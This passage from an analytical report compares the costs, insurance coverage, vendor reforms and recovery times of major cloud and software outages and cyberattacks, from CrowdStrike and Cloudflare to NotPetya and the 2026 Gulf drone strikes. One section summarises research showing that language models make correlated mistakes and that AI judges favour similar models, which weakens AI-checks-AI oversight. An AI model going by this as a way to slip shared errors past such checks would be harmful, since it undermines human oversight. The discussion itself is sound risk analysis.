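| Microsoft 365, worldwide | $7 billion | World | 0.006% | 31 min |
| Microsoft 365, United States | $4.2 billion | United States | 0.013% | 1 h 9 min |
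| US ground stop | $1.9 billion | United States | 0.006% | 31 min |

Even if every estimate here is ten times too low, each outage cost less than one day's output. Lost revenue also tends to overstate lost output, since a shop that misses a $100 sale still has the goods. But money is a poor measure of the harm done by a cancelled surgery.

Some early guesses were much less plausible. After the AWS outage of October 2025, PC Gamer's *Estimates on the financial impact of yesterday's AWS outage* quoted the head of the monitoring firm Catchpoint as saying that the cost would reach "hundreds of billions". Even $200 billion would be more than half of the world's daily output, which is hard to believe for a fault in one cloud region.

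A power cut is a useful comparison because it stops nearly everything in the area it hits. Anderson's firm puts the direct cost of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada at $10.7 billion in today's money, or over $200 for each of the 50 million people who lost power. The Microsoft outage cost about $17 for each of some 420 million users.

### Why insurers expect to pay so little

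During the Microsoft outage, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated that insurers would pay between $300 million and $500 million, according to Teleborsa's *Blackout Microsoft, Morningstar DBRS stima danni assicurati* (2026). This is 4 to 7 per cent of Anderson's figure of $7 billion. Insured losses are only the part of the total that companies can pass on to insurers, so the two figures don't conflict.

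Some insurance policies pay only for malicious attacks, not technical faults. Others start paying only after a waiting period, which the reinsurance broker Marsh Re put at four hours for small companies and 12 or more for large ones, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026).

The waiting period can greatly affect how much of a loss a policy covers. Suppose two offices, one in New York and one in London, both work from nine to five and have policies that cover only what is lost after the first 12 hours. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on the Thursday to 16:10 on the Friday, so each office lost 7 hours 50 minutes of working time. The New York policy would cover just over a quarter of the lost hours, because most of them fell on the Thursday, within the waiting period. The London policy would cover more than nine-tenths, because the outage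 began there late in the afternoon.

Companies must also prove that they lost earnings or spent extra money. A customer who couldn't order on Thursday may have ordered on Monday, in which case the sale was only delayed. Large companies also usually bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policy limits are low compared with what an outage can cost. For these reasons Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the Fortune 500's CrowdStrike losses. It took that percentage from past studies and multiplied it by its own estimate of total losses, so the insured figure is not an independent check on that estimate.

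Insurance specialists also disagree about insured losses from the Microsoft outage. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, expected less than $100 million and put a cautious upper limit at $350 million, while its competitor Kovrr thought losses could reach $700 million, according to Lebanon 24's *تعطل مايكروسوفت 365 في أكثر من 70 دولة.. كم بلغت الخسائر؟*. CyberCube's estimate was low partly because companies had other ways to communicate.

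### What kept going

Many of those alternatives were older methods. Financial traders used telephones and even fax machines, and the stock exchange operator Euronext asked listed companies to phone about urgent matters because it couldn't receive their emails, according to Newmoney's *Παγκόσμιο μπλακ άουτ στη Microsoft*. The Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage* describes office workers calling colleagues or walking to their desks. Some local governments asked residents to call.

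In Britain, some health service staff kept patients moving through the system by going back to paper records. But hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

The American air traffic failure put lives at risk more directly. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the network that carries radar data and radio calls became unstable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Overloaded network that grounded US flights*. Business Today's *US flight chaos* gives 4,042, which is Flightradar24's count of flights heading for US airports. Controllers brought the aircraft down with intermittent radio and radar. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said controllers never completely lost either, according to The Korea Times' *US to resume flights after air traffic network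 failure sparks chaos* (2026).

Two features of air traffic control probably helped. The trouble was in the centres that handle planes at high altitude, while separate facilities guide them near airports and on the runway. And once the Federal Aviation Administration had stopped all departures, controllers had fewer planes to handle with every landing. The halt led to nearly 10,000 cancelled flights by 11:30 that night. A hospital or a power grid has no equivalent of grounding planes.

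After the CrowdStrike crash, customers of an affected company could often turn to a competitor that ran other software or had repaired its computers sooner. Such fallbacks become harder to find as more of the alternatives depend on the same supplier. For example, a company that makes its phone calls through Teams can't switch from email to calling if Outlook and Teams fail together.

### The danger of everyone using the same thing

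In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists compared the world's reliance on Microsoft's operating systems to a *monoculture*, a field planted with a single crop. An attacker who finds a flaw in one computer can use it against nearly all of them, just as a pest that can kill one plant can kill the whole field. Among other remedies, they proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

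A company with two operating systems has to train staff for both and fix the flaws in both. Having both helps only if the systems still running can do the work of those that failed. An airline that kept its crew schedules on Windows and its bookings on Linux would still have been in trouble on 19 July.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that relying on the same algorithm can do harm even if nothing breaks. In their model, two employers hire from the same pool of applicants, one after the other. Each can rank the applicants by its own judgement or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, they work from one list with the same mistakes in it, and the second employer takes the next name. If both use their own judgement, the second employer may spot a good applicant whom the first underrated. They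 proved that under some conditions each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used it.

Buying AI systems from different companies may reduce the problem without eliminating it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

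Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). After correcting for how often very accurate models agree just by being right, they found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Models used as judges also favoured answers from models similar to themselves. Both studies cover older models than those in use in late 2026, so the size of the overlap may have changed.

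The overlap matters if one AI system checks another's work. Suppose each gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, and a person looks at a case only when their answers differ. A mistake gets through only when both give the same wrong answer. With three possible wrong answers and independent errors, that happens in about 1 case in 300. If the second system instead fails on half of the cases where the first does (an invented figure), and the two then give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, mistakes get through in 3 cases in 100, nine times as often.

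### A fault in several companies' products at once

Each outage compared here came from a fault in one company's software or one organisation's network, although the effects often spread much further. None came from a flaw in several competitors' products at once.

The studies of AI errors don't show that such a failure is likely, because two models can give the same wrong answer in a test without failing at the same moment. AI companies run separate data centres and release updates on different days, so one bad update would probably not take down all their services. A weakness that their models share would more likely lead to the same bad decision in many places, with no crash to alert anyone. A customer who noticed and switched to a competitor's model might get the same decision again.

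Nobody can estimate the cost of suppliers failing together by scaling up the losses in the table. Two failing at once could do far more than twice the damage of one, because each supplier's customers would otherwise have turned to the other.

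## Do the reforms made after an outage prevent the next one?

After a large outage, the company at fault usually promises changes, its customers may rearrange their systems, and legislators sometimes write new rules. The company's promises are the easiest to check because many include dates.

### Cloudflare's repair programme

Cloudflare's record is the best documented. On 5 December 2025, 17 days after an oversized settings file disrupted its whole network, Cloudflare had another outage. It was rolling out protection against a security flaw in React, software that many websites use. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the protection caused an error in an internal testing tool, staff turned the tool off everywhere at once, and doing so triggered a hidden bug. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the changes it had planned after the November outage would have helped, but that it had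 "not finished deploying them yet".

Two weeks later Cloudflare put a programme called Code Orange ahead of all other work. *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the December outage affected 28 per cent of the applications behind the company's network for about 25 minutes. It sets the end of March 2026 as the deadline for most of the repairs. The main repair was to release settings in stages, with automatic checks, as Cloudflare already did with software.

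Cloudflare had made a narrower version of this promise six years earlier. After the firewall outage of July 2019, Graham-Cumming wrote that the company would also release firewall rules in stages, except in emergencies. It continued to release other settings everywhere at once.

Code Orange also aimed to replace risky manual work with automation, and this caused the next outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called *prefixes*, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that traffic for those addresses should come to it. When a customer wanted a prefix removed, an employee used to do it by hand. On 20 February 2026 Cloudflare installed an automatic cleanup job instead. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain what it did:

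1. The job requested a list of prefixes from Cloudflare's address database, using the label "pending_delete" with no value after it.
2. The program answering the request checked whether the label had a value. Since it had none, the program ignored the label and returned every customer prefix.
3. The job treated everything on the list as due for deletion and began working through it at 17:56 UTC.

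An engineer stopped the job at 18:46, after it had deleted about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes. At that rate, deleting all of them would have taken about three and a quarter hours. Three-quarters of the prefixes remained because the job was slow, whereas the November file had spread in seconds.

Engineers had tested the steps customers would follow to remove a prefix, but not the job acting on its own. Most affected customers could restore their own prefixes from 19:19. For about 300 prefixes, Cloudflare had to resend the missing settings to every machine in its network, which took until 23:03. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, but its timeline adds up to 5 hours 7 minutes. On that timeline, detection took 17 minutes, containment 33 minutes and restoration 4 hours 17 minutes.

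A system for quickly restoring an earlier state was part of Code Orange but wasn't ready when Cloudflare had its February 20 outage. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers this unavoidable, since repairs take time and the risk remains until they are finished. He also points out that cleanup is always dangerous, because someone has to be sure that nobody still uses what they are deleting.

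Cloudflare reported in its *Code Orange* update of May 2026 that the work was complete. Settings now generally go out in stages, and a tool called Snapstone reverses them automatically if errors appear. A program that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one, much as Akamai's crash rejection did two decades ago. More than 200 staff practised emergency access in an April drill. New coding rules ban the shortcut that crashed in November, and AI systems check every code change against the rules. Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

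### CrowdStrike and the Windows kernel

CrowdStrike's repairs directly addressed what had gone wrong. It made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, began releasing channel files in stages, and gave customers some control over when they receive those files. Another crash of millions of computers would be hard to hide, and none seems to have followed.

Because other companies also run security software in the kernel, Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 and discussed staged releases as a short-term step, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* (2025) reports that Microsoft later required antivirus companies in its partner programme to stage their releases and test how they would respond to an incident.

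The more ambitious reform is to move security products out of the kernel, so that a faulty one can crash without stopping Windows. Microsoft planned to give some vendors a private preview of the necessary Windows features in July 2025. Bitdefender and CrowdStrike gave supportive statements for Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). But until each vendor rebuilds its product and each customer installs the new version, a faulty kernel driver can still crash the whole computer.

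Microsoft has also built a feature called quick machine recovery. When a computer can't start, the feature lets it go online from its recovery environment and download a repair. This would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, but it might have spared technicians many trips to individual desks.

### Different faults of the same kind

AWS's Northern Virginia region is known for outages. InformationWeek's *15 Years of Cloud Outages* lists one there in October 2012, when the region was already AWS's busiest. The region has had at least six more since 2017, each with a different cause. Four are among the cloud outages compared earlier. The others were a power failure in December 2021, which Network Computing calls the smallest of AWS's three outages that month, and an overheating incident in May 2026, which took 21 and a half hours to mostly repair, according to Financial Express (2026).

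AWS does repair the specific fault each time. After October 2025, for example, it turned off automatic updates to DynamoDB's addresses worldwide until it could fix the race condition. None of the large outages compared earlier was an exact repeat of a previous one. This may be because engineers are good at fixing a fault they have found, or because exact repeats were unlikely anyway.

The same *kinds* of fault come back often, sometimes at the same company:

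| Kind of fault | Earlier case | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Settings or data sent everywhere at once | Cloudflare, July 2019 | CrowdStrike, July 2024; Google, June 2025; Cloudflare, November and December 2025 |
| Code that can't handle unexpected data | Google, March 2022 | CrowdStrike, July 2024; Google, June 2025; Cloudflare, November and December 2025 |
| Waiting work overwhelms recovering machines | AWS, October 2025 | Microsoft Azure, February and May 2026; Microsoft 365, November 2026 |

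Google's outage of March 2022, which affected Spotify and Discord for over two hours, began with new code that wrongly assumed a data format change was complete. Three years later, other Google code crashed when it processed a policy with blank fields.

Microsoft had the third kind of fault three times in ten months. On 3 February 2026 a service in Azure, its cloud business, repeatedly collapsed under its backlog. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), engineers removed all traffic at 03:55 UTC, had every machine healthy by 04:20 and finished gradually restoring traffic at 06:05. The entry for 29 May describes another service that began to recover, then failed again when programs kept repeating their failed requests. In November, restarted email gateways collapsed in the same way. A plan for restarting a whole fleet without traffic would probably have saved time.

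CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* reports that Microsoft had also blamed an earlier outage in 2026 on reduced capacity during maintenance, one of the three conditions in November.

Safeguards can have gaps. After a gateway incident in Azure, apparently the one that began on 30 September 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that updates it had paused could resume on large numbers of gateways at once. According to the repair list in Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the company expected to fix this by October, by making paused updates resume in stages, and to finish two other repairs by March 2027.

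The same kinds of fault probably recur because a company repairs the component that failed, while other teams' components still have the same weakness. Competitors may read the published report, but they have to look for the weakness in their own systems. Until something breaks, they must weigh that search against other work their engineers could be doing.

Microsoft's plan after the November outage does address the kind of fault as well as the defect. ITHome (2026) gives these dates:

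- By the end of 2026, a regional fault should move only that region's Teams traffic, and customers should get automatic notices sooner.
- By the end of March 2027, different services should have separate gateway capacity, so that one can't exhaust another's.

Microsoft also plans to load-test its newest servers with realistic traffic and to protect servers returning to service. 365Fanatic notes that some of the planned changes have no date. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) opens with a standard legal notice that its contents are not "a commitment on the part of Microsoft".

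### What customers can change

Customers can't repair a supplier's software, but they can prepare for its failure. The clearest evidence that preparation matters comes from a case of physical damage. In March 2026, drone strikes hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and some data that customers had stored only there could not be recovered, according to the outage tracker that Financial Express cites. Keeping a copy in another region would have preserved that data.

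Copies and second suppliers cost money every month, and they help only if they are separate. Philip Ma, an investor quoted in Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), warned that another application offers little protection if it depends on the same systems that have failed. Customers also have to know whose system has failed before they can switch. According to a ThousandEyes report cited in Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026), customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of its February outage.

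CrowdStrike's customers can now wait to receive a new file until others have it. This lowers their risk of a crash but delays their protection against new attacks. Waiting also lowers the risk only if some customers go first, because if all of them waited a day, no faults would show up during that day.

Large customers can negotiate for help. During the November outage, the Australian government used an agreement with Microsoft to ask for priority in repairs. Such priority helps those who have it, but it may only change the order in which customers recover.

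### New law

The strictest rules on outages apply to finance. *Regulation SCI*, which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers stock exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading systems. They must have procedures to keep their systems reliable, test those systems, review them every year and report serious faults to the SEC promptly. They must also keep backup systems elsewhere and plan to restore their most critical functions within two hours of a major disruption and resume trading by the next business day. The rule doesn't cover most ordinary brokers. The SEC proposed adding the largest ones in 2023 but dropped the proposal in 2025.

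The SEC has enforced Regulation SCI several times. In 2018 the NYSE and two sister exchanges paid $14 million to settle charges that included inadequate backup planning, and in 2024 the NYSE's parent company paid $10 million because its subsidiaries were slow to report a network intrusion. In both cases, the charges under the rule concerned preparation or reporting.

Backup systems, like Cloudflare's cleanup job, are meant to make a system safer but can add new ways for it to fail. In January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold its opening auctions in many stocks, and prices swung wildly. The exchange traced the failure to a manual error in its disaster-recovery setup.

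The European Union's *Digital Operational Resilience Act* has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must test their systems, report major incidents, keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave an important supplier. European supervisors can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike. Suppliers that refuse to provide information or allow an inspection can be fined daily, up to 1 per cent of their average daily worldwide turnover. Supervisors can only recommend changes to a supplier's systems, but national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier as a last resort.

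Britain has had similar rules for *critical third parties* since January 2025. They require suppliers designated by the Treasury to test their resilience and report incidents. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers when the AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted British banks, so the rules did not yet apply to anyone.

Both regimes are too new for a comparison of outages before and after them to show much. The Market Access Rule had applied for about a year when Knight's software failed, which is a reason for caution about whether such reforms prevent outages.

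### Counting outages

If reforms worked across the industry, one might expect outages to become rarer. Control Plane, which sells software for running applications on several clouds, tracks major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. According to Financial Express, its tracker listed 62 between January 2020 and 10 November 2026, including 18 in 2026.

That leaves 44 for the six years from 2020 to 2025, or about 7 a year, compared with 18 by 10 November 2026, a pace of 21 a year. If the true rate had stayed the same and outages were independent, the chance of 18 or more by that date would be about 1 in 10,000. Something has changed, but it may be how outages are counted rather than how often they happen. A company that sells protection against cloud outages has a reason to look hard for them, and old outages are harder to find than new ones.

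Financial Express describes nine of the tracker's 2026 outages. Five came from power or cooling failures, two from drone strikes in the same war, and two from software or settings. Better rollouts could not have prevented the first seven.

Other counts differ enormously because they define an outage differently. On 3 September 2026, IncidentHub had recorded 76 Cloudflare outages in the previous 30 days, while Cloudflare insisted that it had no significant disruption, according to IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026). Figures in S&P Global (2021) imply that ThousandEyes detected about 300 internet outages worldwide in one week of early 2021, nearly five times as many as Control Plane lists for almost seven years.

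Growth in the number of services distorts a simple count of outages. A provider with 100 services, each with a 2 per cent chance of a major outage in a year, should expect two a year. If it expands to 300 services and halves the risk of each, it should expect three, so its count rises even though every service has become more reliable.

Rates avoid this problem, but they show different trends. In the Uptime Institute's annual surveys of data-centre operators, the share reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 78 per cent in 2020 to 53 per cent in 2024. But Microsoft's published uptime for Microsoft 365 fell to a record low of 99.526 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Telkom University's *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* (2026). That is about ten hours of downtime in three months. The surveys mainly cover buildings and equipment, which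 may be improving while the software is not.

Each outage may also be doing more damage. A survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, found that the cost of downtime to the world's 2,000 largest companies had risen by 50 per cent in two years (Millward 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*).

### The best case for reform

The best evidence that reform works is that Cloudflare's later failures were small, which was the aim of "Code Orange: Fail Small". In October 2026 a fault at an outside connectivity provider slowed some traffic in North America for just under three hours, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Oct 23, 2026* (2026). On 26 November a fault kept a small group of customers out of their control panel for less than an hour, but visitors to their websites noticed nothing, according to Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit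 përpara Black Friday*.

Seven months without a global outage is weak evidence that the reforms work, however. If Cloudflare averaged one a year, it would still have about a 56 per cent chance of going seven months without one. Before July 2019 it had gone six years without one, with none of these reforms in place.

Regular figures on how many releases Snapstone stops, and how far each had spread, would be much better evidence than a quiet year.

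## How long does recovery take when the damage is deliberate?

An attacker can choose what to destroy, including the backups and tools that engineers would use for repairs. But in most of the attacks compared here, the attackers left or lost access after doing the damage, so these cases fall between an accident and a defection.

Two times matter for each attack. The first is how long the victim took to resume its most important work, by hand if necessary, and the second is how long it took to return to normal.

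### The switch that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry, a ransomware program, spread by itself between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. On Friday 12 May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it locked 34 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) out of some of their devices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, many because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution.

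That evening a security researcher registered a web address that WannaCry tried to contact before locking a computer. WannaCry went ahead only if nothing answered, so new infections did no harm. Computers that it had already locked stayed locked, just as crashed computers stayed down after CrowdStrike withdrew its file.

Twenty of the 25 infected trusts with acute hospitals kept treating emergency patients all weekend. The other five sent some patients elsewhere, and by 16 May only two hospitals were still diverting patients. The National Audit Office dates the disruption from 12 to 19 May.

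In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (2019), Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues compared hospital records from infected and uninfected trusts. Infected trusts admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients in the week of the attack. Each of their emergency departments saw about 19 fewer people a day that week and still about 6 fewer a day the week after. The researchers found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they call this a crude measure of harm. They also cite a government estimate that the attack cost the NHS about £92 million, including £73 million to restore data and systems.

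The switch worked because of a quirk in the attackers' program, and they could have released a version without it. In the following days, other people flooded the address with traffic, apparently hoping to knock it offline and restart WannaCry, but they failed.

### NotPetya at Maersk

NotPetya appeared six weeks later, on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was to destroy. Attackers hid it in an update to tax software used by companies doing business in Ukraine, and it spread through each company's network. It reached about 7,000 companies, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial equipment, puts the worldwide cost at about $10 billion, which is within the range of estimates for the CrowdStrike crash.

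Maersk had patched the flaw that WannaCry used, but NotPetya could also steal passwords. The day before the attack, an administrator with access to the whole network had logged in to the machine running the tax software. NotPetya used that administrator's credentials to infect about 55,000 laptops and PCs and thousands of servers in seven minutes, as Maersk's technology chief, Adam Banks, explained in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and more than half the servers.

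Banks ordered Maersk's whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. By then, only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office were working. Microsoft found a way to unlock infected machines, but only one at a time, so Maersk decided to wipe everything and start again.

The hardest thing to replace was Active Directory, the Windows system that records every user and computer on a network and what each may do. Without it, staff couldn't log in and programs couldn't identify each other. Maersk's copies updated one another over the network, so NotPetya reached all but one, in Lagos, which was offline because of a power cut. An administrator removed its disk, which Maersk collected by corporate jet. By Banks's estimate, this saved up to four weeks. Rebuilding the directory still took nine days, which a Maersk security executive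 called not "good enough", according to Dark Reading.

Maersk was also lucky that NotPetya couldn't infect its mainframes, Linux servers or main data storage. The company could therefore restore its business data once it had working computers. Its chief executive said no data was lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017).

About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's own technology staff of 2,000. Maersk couldn't buy enough USB sticks to send clean software to its offices, so it sent the software over its helpers' networks and copied it on to sticks locally. Ports in many countries let Maersk's goods through for four weeks without customs clearance, on the understanding that it would file the paperwork later. Banks credited this with getting 95 per cent of containers to their destinations on time.

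How long did it all take? Fortune (2017) reported that the key applications were open again within a week. Maersk's chairman later spoke of reinstalling everything in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. The consultants' own account, Deloitte's *UK Impact Report*, gives five weeks for the core systems, and a talk by Banks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* gives the stages in between. Most of these figures can be true together, because they measure different things:

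| Time after the attack | What was working | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Online bookings | Fortune |
| 6 days | Key applications for customers | Fortune |
| 9 days | Active Directory | Dark Reading |
| 2 weeks | Business back to normal, all global applications restored | Los Angeles Times, Infosecurity Magazine |
| 4 weeks | All laptops | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 5 weeks | Core computer systems, including servers | Deloitte |
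| 3 months | Everything | Infosecurity Magazine |

The chairman's ten days is hard to square with four weeks for the laptops, unless he was counting only the most urgent work.

### Attacks through management systems

Large organisations control their devices from a central system that can update, lock or erase them remotely. Anyone who takes over that system can do the same.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the network that the American company Viasat used to manage its satellite internet modems in Europe. Viasat reported that they entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and sent the modems ordinary management commands that overwrote part of their memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working. In Germany, about 5,800 wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept generating power.

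Viasat stabilised the network within days. The damaged modems couldn't connect to receive a repair, so the company sent out replacements, nearly 30,000 by 30 March. The old modems' electronics were intact and a factory reset would have fixed them, but posting a new modem was easier than getting the old one reset in a customer's home.

The medical device maker Stryker suffered a similar attack on 11 March 2026. Intruders took over an administrator's account for Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers and phones, and used its standard wipe command to erase almost 80,000 devices within hours. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* attributes these details to an unnamed source familiar with the attack. Handala, a group that researchers link to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000. Antivirus software would not have caught the attack,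 because the intruders erased the devices with software the company had installed itself.

Stryker announced on 15 March that it had contained the incident. Its sales staff were taking orders by hand where they could, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. TechTarget's *News brief* reported that more than a week after the attack the company was still restoring its ordering, shipping and manufacturing systems, and had told regulators that it didn't know when it would finish. The hospital beds and stretchers it had sold kept working because they ran independently of its network. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later advised companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices.

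### Keeping victims solvent

Change Healthcare, owned by UnitedHealth, passes bills and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024 criminals locked its systems with ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected them from other organizations' systems. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but its chief executive told Congress that the attack had also disabled the backups and that staff had rebuilt much of the platform from scratch.

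Electronic pharmacy claims were working again on 7 March, 15 days after the attack. The service that forwards medical bills to insurers took about nine months to recover fully. Doctors could treat patients throughout, but many couldn't get paid, and small practices came close to running out of money. UnitedHealth advanced them about $9 billion, and the government health programme Medicare also paid some bills early.

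The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own systems after discovering a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped on 1 September and began a phased restart on 8 October, and production was back to normal around mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, mostly suppliers and dealers. At the end of September the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion bank loan to the company to protect its suppliers.

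Loans can stop a temporary breakdown from becoming permanent by keeping companies in business while computers are repaired. A parts supplier that goes bankrupt in the fourth week of a shutdown can't reopen when the factory does. Knight Capital needed $400 million from investors for much the same reason.

### Drone strikes on a cloud region

Attackers can also destroy the buildings. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Haranas notes that water from fire suppression caused further damage.

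AWS divides each region into *availability zones*, separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep running when one zone fails. This protects against a fire or a power cut, which is unlikely to hit two zones on the same day. The strikes damaged several zones in both countries. In Bahrain, most customers moved elsewhere after the first zone was damaged in March. When a second zone failed in April, the whole region became unavailable. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

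At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September it gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones. It gave no date for reopening either region, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Most customers were working again long before then because they could move to another region by restoring backups or copying surviving data there.

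### The times compared

| Attack | What it reached | Minimal working | Normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, NHS in England, 2017 | 80 hospital trusts disrupted | Urgent care continued at most hospitals | about 7 days |
| NotPetya, Maersk, 2017 | 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 servers | 3 days | 14 days (all systems: 3 months) |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | A few days for the network | at least 34 days |
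| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Billing for much of American healthcare | 15 days for pharmacies | about 9 months |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | One carmaker and its suppliers | 37 days | about 11 weeks |
| Stryker, 2026 | Almost 80,000 devices | 4 days, with orders by hand | more than a week |
| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | Several zones in two regions | As long as customers took to move | more than 6 months |

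The median time to return to normal after the attacks was at least 34 days, using two weeks for Maersk and the minimum where the full time is unknown. The median for the accidental cloud outages compared earlier was 5 hours 40 minutes, so recovery from the attacks took more than 140 times as long.

That ratio overstates how much longer recovery takes when the damage is deliberate, because it comes from famous attacks, and attacks repaired in an afternoon rarely become famous. Repairing scattered machines by hand is also slow whatever the cause. After the CrowdStrike crash it took nearly 11 days, longer than the NHS took after WannaCry and not much less than Maersk's two weeks.

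### Is it the intent or the destruction?

Accidents rarely destroy data, but recovery can be slow when they do. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because staff had left a setting blank when they created it. UniSuper had backups with another provider, but its members still couldn't log in for about a week, whereas a typical cloud outage lasts hours. Since nobody meant any harm, this suggests that much of the difference in recovery time between outages and attacks comes from having to rebuild what was destroyed.

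In October 2026 a failed power cable and a faulty backup system disrupted Google's London region for about six hours, according to Haranas. Google's equipment was still there when the power returned, whereas AWS had to replace equipment in the Gulf.

Intent matters partly because a deliberate attack is more likely to destroy backups, which an accident would damage only by chance. NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy online backups, according to a Maersk executive quoted by Dark Reading, and the attackers at Change Healthcare also disabled backups.

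Deliberate damage also slows recovery because victims can't trust the computers that still work. A computer that starts after a crash is probably fine, but after an intrusion it may contain a way back in for the attacker, so staff have to check or rebuild it before reconnecting it. Business partners may also refuse to connect until they have proof that the systems are safe.

Recovery from a deliberate attack can take months, as it did after the attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021. The criminals handed over the decryption key without payment within about a week, which removed most of the problem of lost data. Yet the health service needed until September to decrypt all its servers. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*, an account of how the attack disrupted cancer treatment, reports that staff waited four months for consistent access to medical images and five months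 for remote access. Distrust can't explain the whole delay, because part of it came from the number of machines and the age of the systems.

### Recovery while the attacks continue

None of these victims had to repair its systems while the attackers kept breaking them, with two partial exceptions. AWS lost a second Bahrain zone before it had repaired the first. At the end of March 2022, a Viasat official told Reuters that the attackers were still trying to disrupt the network and were changing their methods to test its new defences.

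In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand in one to six hours, but the control systems took much longer to repair.

On 12 December 2023 attackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, which had about 24 million subscribers. Kyivstar began restoring calls the next day and had all services back by 20 December. Ukraine's security service later said it had helped repel several further attempts by the attackers to damage the company during the recovery. Meanwhile, many subscribers bought SIM cards from rival networks.

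Other recoveries took days to weeks. The state railway restored online ticket sales about four days after an attack in March 2025, and its trains kept running. The justice ministry's registers, which record property and company ownership, took about a month to restore after an attack in December 2024.

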